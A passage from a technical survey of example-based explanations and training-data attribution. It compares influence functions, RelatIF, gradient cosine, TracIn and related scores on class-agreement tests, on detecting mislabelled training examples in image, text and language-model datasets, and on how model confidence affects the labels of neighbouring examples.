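Before these tests existed, Barshan and colleagues had noticed that the same few examples appeared for many inputs. An outlier gets a high influence score because reweighting it changes the whole model. To prevent this, their method, RelatIF, limits how much the model may change and finds the training example that changes the test loss most within that limit.

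Let $I(z_{\text{test}}, z)$ be the influence score without its factor $1/n$. If the weight of $z$ changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, the test loss changes by about $|\epsilon|\,|I(z_{\text{test}}, z)|$ and the parameters move a distance of about $|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|$. With a budget of $\delta$ for that distance, the largest permitted $|\epsilon|$ is $\delta / \|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|$. Substituting it gives a change in test loss of $\delta$ times the size of this score:

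$$\frac{I(z_{\text{test}}, z)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\|}$$

The budget is the same for every training example, so it drops out of the ranking.

The other version of RelatIF limits the change in the model's outputs, not in its parameters. It caps the average squared change in loss over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The same steps then lead to

$$\frac{I(z_{\text{test}}, z)}{\sqrt{I(z, z)}}$$

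The denominator is the square root of the example's self-influence, which is high for many mislabelled examples. Hanawa and colleagues tested this version, called relative influence.

Geometrically, an ordinary influence score depends on the projection of the parameter change onto the test gradient, while RelatIF uses the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose one example moves the parameters by 10 units at an angle of 80 degrees to the direction that would help the prediction most, and another moves them by 1 unit at 10 degrees. Their projections are 1.74 and 0.98, so the first example wins although it mostly pushes the model somewhere else. Their cosines are 0.17 and 0.98, so under RelatIF the second wins easily. (The output-based version is also a cosine, but it measures angles with the inverse Fisher matrix.)

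Barshan and colleagues compared the lists for 10,000 test inputs per dataset. They counted how many different training examples appeared in the top five, and recorded the probability that the model gave to those examples' labels:

| Method | MNIST: different examples | MNIST: mean probability | CIFAR-10: different examples | CIFAR-10: mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 4,984 | 0.268 | 4,869 | 0.511 |
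| RelatIF, parameter limit | 29,317 | 0.922 | 26,381 | 0.910 |
| RelatIF, output limit | 30,431 | 0.930 | 26,550 | 0.920 |

The researchers' text gives the CIFAR-10 result for RelatIF as 26,430 examples with a mean probability of 0.928, which differs slightly from both rows. The contrast between RelatIF and influence functions is large whichever figures one uses. The lists have 50,000 places in total, so each chosen CIFAR-10 image appeared about ten times on average under influence functions and about twice under RelatIF. RelatIF also chose much more typical examples. On MNIST, the examples ranked first under influence functions had a mean probability of only 0.168, which means the model got most of these training digits wrong.

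To test whether the more varied examples still affect predictions, the researchers took 100 test digits, removed the top training example for each and retrained a logistic regression model. The test loss changed by 0.0106 on average for examples chosen by influence functions, by 0.0084 or 0.0086 for those chosen by RelatIF, and by 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. Removing RelatIF's examples thus had about four fifths of the effect on the test digit that removing those chosen by influence functions had, but moved the parameters only a tenth as far. The standard errors are large enough that the gap between the two methods may be smaller than these averages suggest. The experiment also used logistic regression, for which influence estimates are most reliable.

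RelatIF also does more than find similar inputs. For the CIFAR-10 network, less than 6 per cent of the examples in its lists appeared in lists of nearest neighbours.

The class test would have missed some of this improvement. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to predict the language of a surname and examined why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. Influence functions returned names such as Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, which the network misclassified as Japanese. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov". All these names are labelled "Russian", so both lists would pass the class test, though only the RelatIF list would make sense to most readers.

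### How much normalising repairs

The gradient cosine does well on the class test for every model, and its lowest success rate was 97 per cent, for the small Segment network. Since people usually see several examples, Hanawa and colleagues also ran a version in which all of the top ten must have the predicted label. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the gradient cosine passed this version on 92 per cent of test inputs. The cosine of last-layer features fell from 78 per cent with one example to 33 per cent with ten. The gradient dot product passed on 15 per cent and influence functions on none.

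For photographs, the gradient cosine reliably finds examples with the right label, but often from the wrong subclass. With the small networks, it found the right subclass 97 per cent of the time on MNIST but only 43 per cent on CIFAR-10. When all ten examples had to match, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 1 per cent. With a larger network, MobileNetV2, the figures were 54 per cent for one example and 6 per cent for all ten. Comparing the values in all of that network's hidden layers instead raised them to 71 and 16 per cent.

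Relative influence raised the success rate from 0.09 to 0.82 for the small MNIST network, but on CIFAR-10 the rate stayed close to the chance rate of 0.10. Large norms can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because relative influence removes them. Relative influence differs from the gradient cosine only in using the inverse Hessian, and the gradient cosine scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the same two models.

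The inverse Hessian can change which inputs count as similar, which might explain some of the loss of class agreement. But for logistic regression, the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix are in theory the same, so normalising either score should give the same list. On CIFAR-10, the normalised Fisher kernel scored 0.99 and relative influence scored 0.13. This gap suggests a numerical problem, probably because the experiment estimated or inverted the two matrices differently.

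The AGNews results are also puzzling. Hanawa and colleagues report a success rate of 1.00 for that kind of network, but they print the top relative-influence example for four headlines, and three of those examples come from a class other than the predicted one. Barshan and colleagues found that the Hessian and the Fisher matrix gave similar examples in practice, and on CIFAR-10 their method returned images of dogs that looked like the dog in the test image. They added damping to the Hessian but didn't count how often the labels matched. The average of 0.779 is therefore a poor guide to how relative influence performs when it is computed well.

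### What a high success rate can hide

A method could pass the class test every time by picking a random training example with the predicted label. The gradient cosine depends on that label through the residual, so its score of 0.996 is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine by itself did about as well as chance on the subclass test.

This had to happen because the subclass test uses models with two classes, where the residual cosine is exactly 1 for every example with the predicted label and −1 for every other example. It separates A from B perfectly but gives a cat in A the same score as a ship in A. Any success the gradient cosine has on subclasses must come from the rest of the gradient.

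A method can also do well on the class test without using the model. On MNIST, choosing examples by the cosine similarity between raw pixels passed the test on 94 per cent of test inputs for the small network, because two handwritten 3s tend to have dark pixels in the same places.

The results are not split by confidence or by whether the prediction was correct. For some models, however, the totals limit how many wrong predictions could have received an example from a class other than the predicted one. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 65 per cent of its test inputs, yet the gradient cosine's success rate rounds to 1.00, so it must have returned an example with the predicted label for nearly all of the wrong predictions. The small CIFAR-10 network misclassified 28 per cent of its test inputs, and about 1 per cent failed the class test. Even if every failure fell on a wrong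 prediction, only about one wrong prediction in twenty or thirty had a mismatch.

The totals are much less informative for accurate models. The small Segment network misclassified about 2 per cent of its test inputs, and the gradient cosine failed on about 3 per cent, so that total would be possible even if every wrong prediction had a mismatched example. The researchers don't report confidence, so no similar comparison is possible for it.

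If a model calls a cat a dog, a method passes the test by showing a dog. That may be the right explanation of the mistake, but it won't alert the user to it. A method also fails the test by showing a training example from another class, even if that example really did support the prediction, as Koh and Liang's dogs did for a fish. The gradient cosine only moves such an example down the list, where users won't see it.

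The worry that mismatched examples discourage people from using an accurate model is based on earlier psychological research, which found that people stop relying on an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. Neither Hanawa and colleagues nor Barshan and colleagues tested their explanations on users, though the latter suggest a large user study.

All these models were small, even for their time. The convolutional networks had about 12,000 parameters in one study and 24,000 in the other. MobileNetV2 had 2.2 million, and the researchers left out influence functions for it because inverting the matrix took too long.

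### Later tests

Influence functions don't always fail the class test, and a result from one network may not hold for another. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) ran both tests with a small network on MNIST and with ResNet-18, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-10. They computed influence functions for the last layer only. The success rate on the class test was 0.107 for MNIST, about chance level, but 0.835 for CIFAR-10. They suspect the MNIST rate was low because the last layer of that network has few parameters.

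Yolcu and colleagues also tested a normalised score that compares gradients of raw class scores instead of losses, so it contains no residuals and doesn't favour training examples with high losses. For ResNet-18, its success rate was 0.868 on the class test and 0.841 on the subclass test, where influence functions reached 0.480. A normalised score can therefore distinguish subclasses of photographs quite well, at least in this network. However, the same score was among the worst at finding mislabelled training examples, because it ignores high losses.

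The 0.868 figure probably understates how often the labels matched the prediction. DualView, the researchers' proposed method, got the same result on CIFAR-10, and the two methods also tied at 0.979 on MNIST. DualView refits the last layer as a support vector machine and splits a class's score into contributions from training examples. If the network's features can't be negative, its formula never gives examples with other labels a positive contribution, so the examples it chooses should always match the predicted class. The ties make sense if the researchers checked labels against the true class instead. The classifier's accuracy would then set the maximum, and the 0.835 for influence functions would be close to it.

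Class agreement has since become a routine check. *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024), a software toolkit for evaluating explanation methods, includes both tests and the count of different examples that Barshan and colleagues introduced. Its sample code uses the predicted class both as the label to explain and as the label to check, which avoids the ambiguity in the DualView results. Its documentation lists ready-made class tests for networks up to the size of ResNet-50, which classifies animal photographs, and BERT, a language model. These make it easier to compare methods on the same model, but the class test still combines the results for all test inputs into one success rate.

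In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) use a newer method to try to avoid favouring mislabelled examples without dividing by a norm. They score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without them, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that stands in for the network. In a standard Gaussian process, uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie and not on their labels, which may be why a wrong label doesn't raise an example's score. The method also favours sets whose members don't repeat one another. They show that for a single example it agrees with classical influence scores, so its main advantage may lie in choosing the list as a whole.

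*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the class test to language models, where the "class" of a training text is its task, its source dataset or a label that marks it as safe or unsafe. AirRep, which learns a representation of texts for attribution, did better than the gradient-based LoGra at finding training texts with the same safety label as the test text. But GTE-Small, a general-purpose text-similarity model, beat both, although it uses no information about the model whose output is being explained.

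## What do wrongly labelled training examples do to explanations, and can they be found first?

A few training examples with very large gradients can appear in the explanations of many unrelated test inputs, and these examples are often mislabelled or ambiguous. RelatIF and the gradient cosine rank them lower, which makes the explanations easier to read but can also remove the examples that account for a prediction. The alternative is to find the wrong labels first. Influence scores can help, although mislabelled and hard examples often get similar scores.

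### Outliers in unrelated explanations

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) compared influence functions, RelatIF, TracIn and datamodels in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*. They used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, and 5,574 text messages labelled as spam or "ham" (legitimate messages). For each dataset, they trained a few extra layers on top of a ready-made network (InceptionV3 for photographs, BERT for messages).

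They measured relevance as the average similarity between a test input and the examples shown for it. The popularity of a training example is the share of explanations that contain it. The active domain is the number of different training examples that a method ever shows. Overlap compares two random explanations: it is the number of examples they share, divided by the number of different examples in the two lists together. With five examples per explanation, the results for the photographs were:

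| Method | Relevance | Active domain (normalised) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.52 | 0.059 | 0.14 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.55 | 0.017 | 0.56 |
| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

An overlap of 0.56 means two random TracIn explanations typically shared three or four of their five pictures. Influence function explanations shared about one, and RelatIF explanations usually shared none. Each picture has only one recorded label, so a picture that appears in explanations of both dog and fish predictions must have a label that differs from the predicted class in some of them.

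The pictures chosen most often as explanations usually had a high loss compared with other pictures. For influence functions, datamodels and TracIn, the two chosen most often were so ambiguous that a person would struggle to classify them. Their losses were still small in absolute terms. The researchers' plot covers losses up to about 0.05, at which the model still gives the recorded label a probability of 95 per cent. Outliers can therefore dominate even when a network fits all its training labels well, because the other examples' gradients are even smaller.

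Some of the figures look wrong. By definition, the active domain can't shrink when the lists get longer, yet it falls from 0.095 to 0.040 for influence functions as the lists grow from two examples to ten. The researchers may have divided by the total number of places in the lists instead of the size of the training set, in which case the number of different examples does grow for all four methods. TracIn's relevance also drops from 0.55 with five examples to 0.27 with ten. The next five pictures would need an average similarity of about zero to cause that drop, which is hard to believe when all the pictures show dogs or fish. Neither problem affects the ranking of the methods with five examples.

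In a later paper, *AIDE*, the same group (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in the text messages. They paired each of 100 test messages with its ten most similar and ten least similar messages, and checked whether similar messages got similar explanations. RelatIF mostly gave similar explanations to similar messages. With influence functions and datamodels, similar and dissimilar pairs were hard to tell apart by their explanations, and TracIn gave identical explanations to messages that had little in common.

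### A rule with exceptions

High relevance and low overlap don't show that the examples caused the prediction. To test whether they did, Nematov and colleagues needed predictions whose causes they knew, so they planted rules in the spam data. One rule was that all French messages are spam. The original data contained no French, so they added 110 French messages, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as ham, which breaks the rule.

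Another rule labelled short messages containing a question mark as spam. About 200 messages fitted this rule, all originally labelled ham, and the researchers relabelled 157 of them. The third rule labelled messages containing four consecutive digits as ham. Of 512 such messages, 504 were originally labelled spam, and after the change 398 were labelled ham. The researchers then checked that the model had learned the rules. On test messages covered by a rule, its accuracy was 83, 85 and 92 per cent.

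If the model classifies a new French message as spam, the French spam messages should be supporters and the French ham messages opposers. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers measured the share of displayed messages that met the rule's condition, whatever their label, and called this share correctness. With five examples, it was 0.80 for influence functions, 0.75 for datamodels, 0.31 for TracIn and 0.30 for RelatIF, even though RelatIF had the best relevance.

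The *AIDE* version scores the two groups separately. It gives the share of rule followers among the top supporters and the share of rule breakers among the top opposers:

| Method | French: followers | French: breakers | Question mark: followers | Question mark: breakers | Digits: followers | Digits: breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
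| Datamodels | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| TracIn | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Most of the opposers that influence functions chose were rule breakers. RelatIF chose few, but still far more than expected by chance, since the 22 French ham messages make up less than half a per cent of the data. AIDE, the group's own method, also requires examples to resemble the test input, and it scored 0.80 or more in every column.

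Nematov and colleagues attribute RelatIF's result to how it treats examples with high loss. The model has learned that French messages are spam, so it gives the French ham messages a low probability of being ham, which results in high losses and large gradients. RelatIF removes the advantage that large gradients give these messages.

This can't be the whole explanation, because RelatIF doesn't penalise a long gradient any further. A French ham message should still rank high if its gradient points clearly against the test message's. But in a two-class model, the residuals of all ham messages point in the same direction. Once the length of the residuals no longer counts, only the features can separate the French exceptions from thousands of ordinary ham messages, many of which probably score about as well.

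RelatIF would mostly hide the exceptions, which matter to anyone who wants to know why the model is unsure about French messages or who suspects that their labels are inconsistent. The French rule is the most convincing of the three because the training set has no other French messages from which the model could have learned to treat French as spam. But correctness only shows that a message belongs to the right group, and the researchers didn't remove individual messages to see whether the prediction changed.

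### Self-influence and hard examples

If wrong labels can dominate explanations and hiding them has a cost, it would be better to correct them before computing any explanations. The usual tool is self-influence, the influence score of a training example on itself. For last-layer gradients without the Hessian, putting the same example on both sides of the formula gives

$$\|r\|^2\,\|f\|^2$$

where $r$ is the residual and $f$ the features. Self-influence is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability, which is often true of a wrong label. It needs no trusted data and no test inputs.

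The formula contains nothing about whether the label is correct, however. Here are five training pictures with invented probabilities and features of equal length:

| Training picture | Recorded label | Probabilities (cat, dog, frog) | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | cat | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Dog with a wrong label | frog | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 1.535 |
| Frog that looks like a dog | frog | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 1.535 |
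| Cat and dog together | cat | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.455 |
| Dog whose wrong label the model has memorised | cat | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.001 |

The mislabelled dog scores about 400 times as high as the typical cat, as intended. But the odd-looking frog, which is correctly labelled, gets the same score as the dog. The picture of both animals, whose label is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, scores over a hundred times as high as the typical cat. The example with the memorised wrong label scores lowest.

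The inverse Hessian can make the confusion worse because it gives more weight to directions in which the training loss curves little, which are the directions that few training examples affect. A correctly labelled picture with rare features can therefore have a high self-influence even if its residual is moderate.

For these reasons, a ranking by self-influence is best used as a list of examples for a person to check. Automatically deleting the top-ranked examples could be harmful. If a cleaning program had deleted the accurate records of the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data as outliers, the model would have had no data on children.

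### Labels that the model has memorised

Memorisation is a serious problem because large networks can fit almost any label if they train for long enough. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, using CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of two image datasets that contain real mistakes by human labellers. They measured detection of mislabelled examples by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

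Influence functions and TracIn both scored each training image by its effect on a clean validation set. On the version of CIFAR-10N with the most errors, both reached only 66 per cent in detecting wrong labels at the end of training. Detection had been better earlier, before the network fitted the wrong labels, and it rose and fell with the network's accuracy on clean images. Influence functions reached 79 per cent at the best checkpoint, but the researchers chose that checkpoint by how well it detected errors, which requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

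Their remedy is to take the trained network, tune it briefly on the clean validation images, and then compute

$$\nabla L(z)^{\top} H_{\text{val}}^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

for each training example $z$. This is self-influence with the Hessian of the validation loss. The tuning also looks for a flat minimum, a point where small changes to the parameters barely raise the validation loss, because estimates of loss changes are more accurate there. A high score now marks a suspicious label. All scores are positive, so they don't say whether an example supports or opposes anything.

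Detection rose to 96 per cent on CIFAR-10N and from 57 to 91 per cent on CIFAR-100N. Most of the gain comes from tuning on the validation images, since ordinary tuning without the search for a flat minimum also gave 96 per cent on CIFAR-10N and 90 per cent on CIFAR-100N. GEX, an earlier method that tunes the network on the same clean images 32 times, reached 93 and 90 per cent. Tuning probably helps because correct labels make the network partly forget the wrong ones, so mislabelled images have large gradients again.

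The formula also had to change. At a minimum of the validation loss, the average validation gradient is zero, so the ordinary formula gives every training example an average influence of about zero. When Ye and colleagues used the ordinary formula on the tuned network, detection fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

They also used the score to correct labels by trying every class for each training image and choosing the one that fitted best. This recovered the true label for 86 per cent of the images in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, compared with 19 per cent for ordinary influence functions. On CIFAR-100N it recovered 71 per cent, compared with 58 per cent after ordinary tuning, so flatness did help there. In the last-layer formula, the label with the smallest residual is always the class the model predicts, so the corrected labels may be little more than the tuned network's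 own predictions.

These results show that memorised labels can be recovered with a few thousand trusted images. The odd-looking frog is still a problem, because it will probably have a high loss after tuning too.

### Measuring harm class by class

A more direct test is to check whether a training example harms predictions on a trusted set of examples, whose labels are known to be right, rather than measure how strongly it affects the prediction on itself. The simplest version averages each training example's influence over the whole trusted set and flags those with the lowest averages as possibly mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this average is too noisy, because a mislabelled example mainly harms predictions on its true class and can either help or harm predictions on other classes.

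Their method therefore computes a separate average for each class in the trusted set and keeps the lowest. Consider again the dog labelled "frog", with a residual of $(0.05, 0.85, -0.90)$. Let the trusted set contain confident cats, dogs and frogs with these residuals, and assume equal features:

| Trusted class | Residual (cat, dog, frog) | Score of the dog labelled "frog" | Score of a typical dog |
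|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.005 | −0.003 |
| Dog | 0.03, −0.05, 0.02 | −0.059 | 0.004 |
| Frog | 0.02, 0.03, −0.05 | 0.072 | −0.002 |

The mislabelled dog's average score over all three classes is 0.006, which makes it look slightly helpful, because the benefit to frogs cancels the harm to dogs. Its lowest class score is −0.059, about twenty times as bad as the typical dog's lowest score. In a real network, the average would be somewhat better at revealing the wrong label, because the picture's features resemble those of dogs more than those of frogs, so the harm to dogs would carry more weight.

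The researchers tested the method on film reviews, pairs of sentences, pairs of computer programs and names in news text. For example, they gave a fifth of the sentence pairs random wrong labels and counted how many of the examples ranked most harmful were mislabelled. They used 50 trusted examples per class, and varying the number from 10 to 1,000 made no significant difference. The class-based versions of the gradient dot product, influence functions and TracIn found more errors than the ordinary versions, and their results varied less between runs.

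The gradient cosine did not improve. It was already protected from trusted examples with very long gradients, which cause much of the noise in the other scores. It matches classes best in explanations, but it is not the best score for finding wrong labels because it also discards the length of the training example's gradient, which is useful evidence of an error. The researchers suggest dividing only by the length of the trusted example's gradient.

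By their own formulas, scores within a class shrink as fast as scores between classes when a model becomes more confident, so they are wrong to write that the within-class scores remain large. The method still works because it doesn't depend on that claim. It needs a large residual on the mislabelled example, which disappears if the model memorises the label. Hard examples can also be mistaken for mislabelled ones. A correctly labelled frog that looks like a dog harms predictions on the trusted dog examples in much the same way as a dog labelled "frog", so its lowest class score is also very negative.

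### Which effect should the score measure?

All the scores above measure a change in loss. Li and colleagues argue that researchers often make this choice without noticing. In their account, the influence of a training example is defined only once three things are fixed: the behaviour (the quantity whose change is measured, such as the loss or a raw score), the intervention (such as removing the example or giving it more weight), and the training process that follows (such as one gradient step or complete retraining). Two methods that differ in any of these measure different things, so they can disagree even if neither has any approximation error.

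To show this, the researchers trained a logistic regression model on small pictures of clothes. For that kind of model they could compute each effect almost exactly. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| What changed | Compared rankings | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the strongest rival | 0.75 |
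| Behaviour | Loss and raw score of the true class | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small added weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removal and a larger added weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

The last row means that the gradient dot product and influence functions rank training examples almost independently, although people use both to explain the same loss. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave a similar value, 0.06. For that network, removing training examples and giving them more weight also produced unrelated rankings. Part of that disagreement may be numerical, because such a network has no single best set of parameters to return to after each change.

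The researchers separately measured approximation errors by comparing each estimate with an exact calculation of the same quantity. The errors grew with the size of the parameter change, but they stayed small for the raw score because it is a linear function of the parameters in this model.

### Finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10

The choice of which model behaviour to measure mattered a great deal for finding wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them with random wrong labels, and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images as a trusted set. They ranked the training images by how much each one harmed the network's predictions on the trusted set, using one of three measures: the loss, the raw score of the true class (the target logit), or the margin between that score and the highest score among the other classes. Then they removed the most harmful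 tenth and retrained the network.

Average precision is 1 if all the wrong labels rank above all the correct ones, and about 0.2 for a random ranking here. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian in influence functions.

| Method | Behaviour | Average precision | Wrong labels in the top tenth | Accuracy change after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Loss | 0.401 | 51% | +0.62 |
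| Gradient dot product | Raw score | 0.345 | 39% | −0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | Margin | 0.402 | 51% | +0.24 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 54% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Raw score | 0.602 | 83% | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Margin | 0.468 | 70% | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 65% | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | Raw score | 0.421 | 49% | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Margin | 0.587 | 78% | +2.21 |
| Feature similarity | None | 0.216 | 22% | −2.70 |
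| Random choice | None | 0.198 | 20% | −1.67 |

Replacing the loss with the raw score raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602, but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. LiSSA is therefore much better at finding wrong labels when both methods use the loss, but TracIn is slightly better when each method uses the behaviour that works best for it.

TracIn did best with the raw score at every noise rate from 5 to 40 per cent and with all four networks tested. LiSSA did best with the loss or the margin on ResNet-18, but on MobileNetV2 even its best result was 0.237, only just above chance.

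The last-layer formula suggests why the raw score suits TracIn. Suppose the trusted set has equally many images of each class, as it did here. Let $F_c$ be the average feature product between a training example and the trusted images of class $c$, let $k$ be the example's recorded label and let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$ for it. Up to a constant, the example's effect on the average raw score is

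$$\sum_{j \neq k} p_j\,(F_k - F_j)$$

This score is negative when the picture's features are closer to those of the classes the model prefers than to those of its recorded class. Unlike self-influence, it doesn't flag an example just because the model is unsure of it, since a hard picture that still resembles its own class most has a positive score. It does still wrongly flag the frog that looks like a dog.

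The effect also vanishes when the model has memorised the label, because every $p_j$ is then close to zero. This would explain the results for the gradient dot product, which uses only the final network. When training examples were ranked by raw score, 99.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent had wrong labels, but only 39 per cent of the top 10 per cent did. The method apparently found the few wrong labels that the network had not memorised and missed the rest. TracIn also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when more of the wrong labels still had large residuals. The formula doesn't explain why LiSSA behaves differently, because the inverse Hessian changes which images count as similar.

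The raw score removes the trusted image's residual and keeps the training image's residual, which is essential. When Li and colleagues added the training residual to plain feature similarity, average precision rose from 0.218 to 0.337. When they added only the signal from the trusted images, it was 0.224 or less.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the detection results. Removing a random 1% of the training images lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, more than removing a random 10% did, which the missing data can't explain. Removing the top 1% of any ranking also lowered accuracy, even when almost all the removed labels were wrong. The researchers retrained only once for each of three starting networks, so a point or two is probably due to chance differences between training runs. TracIn's gain of 3.20 points is still large compared with the 1.67-point loss from random removal, and it varied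 little between runs.

Even with the best ranking, removing a tenth of the training set (4,500 images) eliminated only about 40 per cent of the wrong labels. About 3,700 of the removed images were mislabelled and about 760 were correctly labelled. Roughly 13 per cent of the remaining labels were wrong, so many mislabelled examples could still appear in explanations. Li and colleagues measured how removal affected accuracy but did not test whether it improved explanations.

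### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

A training example for a language model can be partly wrong, so the choice of behaviour matters even more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each example had an explanation followed by the answer. In 500 examples they replaced the answer with a wrong one. For example, one explanation said that a car key is about two inches long, but the answer was "2 feet". In another 500 they kept the correct answer but took the explanation from a different question.

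They then tried to find each kind of error by its effect on 500 clean questions, using TracIn, the gradient dot product and two related methods. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.1. For wrong answers, the answer's raw score and its margin over the highest-scoring alternative gave average precisions of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation gave only 0.11 to 0.13. For wrong explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better than either answer measure. With the gradient dot product, it gave 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the answer margin.

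The loss on the whole response, which is the default, found wrong explanations more easily than wrong answers. It averages over all the words, and the answer is only a small part of them. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with average precision of up to 0.97 for wrong answers and 0.76 for wrong explanations.

Similarity between the model's internal representations did no better than chance at finding either kind of error. Combining it with the signals from both the training example and the clean question raised its average precision to 0.98 for wrong answers and 0.51 for wrong explanations. Neither signal helped alone in the layer that gave the best results. As with Gemma and Llama, the best result for wrong explanations was well below that for wrong answers, so a search that removes nearly every wrong answer from a training set could still leave many wrong explanations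 behind.

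## Where classes overlap, does low confidence make an explanation worse?

Even if every wrong label were corrected, some explanations would still include training examples from classes other than the predicted one. Where cats and dogs look alike, the training pictures closest to a cat photograph include dogs, and an explanation that lists them describes the data correctly. Explanations of low-confidence predictions should therefore include more examples from other classes. They can also depend more on chance, because separate training runs may predict different classes for the same input. But confident predictions can have unstable explanations too, and no published study appears to plot the quality of example-based explanations against confidence.

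### The labels that neighbours should have

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 per cent of its predictions with confidence 0.7 are correct. Suppose the model is also right about the class probabilities at one particular input, and consider the training examples in a region so small that these probabilities barely change. Each neighbour's label is then like a random draw from the probabilities that the model reports. On average, the share of neighbours with a label other than the predicted class is one minus the confidence. If the draws are independent, the chance that all five nearest neighbours have the predicted label is the confidence to the fifth power:

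| Confidence | Other labels among five, on average | All five match | At least three match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 24% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 2.25 | 5% | 59% |

At a confidence of 0.55, most of the five neighbours have a label other than the predicted one about 41 per cent of the time, even though nothing is wrong with the data, the model or the choice of neighbours.

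Calibration alone doesn't guarantee these figures, because it is a property of averages. Suppose that, among inputs with confidence 0.55, the predicted class has a true probability of 0.95 for half and 0.15 for the other half. The model is still calibrated, but all five neighbours now match in about 39 per cent of cases. A model that gives easy and hard inputs the same confidence will therefore have more uniform lists than its confidence suggests.

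The calculation is closely related to Cover and Hart's 1967 result on a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier one. The best possible classifier is wrong with probability $1-p$. The copied label is wrong when one of the two examples, the neighbour or the test input, belongs to the likelier class and the other doesn't, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.95$, the best classifier errs 5 per cent of the time and copying errs 9.5 per cent of the time. At $p = 0.55$, the rates are 45 and 49.5 per cent. With unlimited training data, copying has at most twice the error rate of the best classifier. For an explanation, a mismatch means that the neighbour's label differs from the predicted class, not the true label, so the mismatch rate is the lower figure, $1-p$.

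For a calibrated model, a randomly chosen close neighbour would pass the class test of Hanawa and colleagues at a rate equal to the model's accuracy. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 0.35, so such a neighbour would match the prediction about a third of the time, if that model was calibrated. The examples chosen by gradient cosine matched it almost every time. They can still be a good account of what favoured the predicted class, but they don't represent the mix of labels around the input.

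*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a model that computes each prediction as a weighted average over training examples. Its confidence in a class is exactly the share of the weight held by examples with that label, and examples with other labels hold the rest. The closest few examples on their own may explain why the model predicted a label, but according to the paper, they shouldn't be expected to give a well-calibrated probability. At a confidence of 0.55, the share of matching labels among five neighbours has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.55 from 0.75. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about a hundred neighbours.

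According to *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020), a mixed neighbourhood makes the prediction uncertain and the explanation less convincing. This is reasonable, because users should be less convinced by predictions that are wrong almost half the time.

### Overlap or a misplaced boundary?

A model can also be unsure where the classes don't overlap, because limited training data left its boundary in the wrong place. This is a generalisation error, and more data could reduce it. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, with the rest on "dog", for three photographs:

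- One is so blurred that 60 per cent of such photographs show cats. Its five nearest neighbours include three cats and two dogs on average. More data would bring closer neighbours with the same mix of labels.
- One clearly shows a cat in a rare pose. Its neighbours are cats, perhaps distant ones, and more cats in that pose would raise the model's confidence.
- One clearly shows a dog that has ended up on the cat side of the boundary. Its neighbours are dogs, and more data could correct the prediction.

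If the true mix is 60 per cent cats and 40 per cent dogs, all five examples will be cats about 8 per cent of the time and dogs only 1 per cent of the time. Five dogs around a "cat" prediction are therefore fairly strong evidence of a misplaced boundary, while a mixed list suggests overlap.

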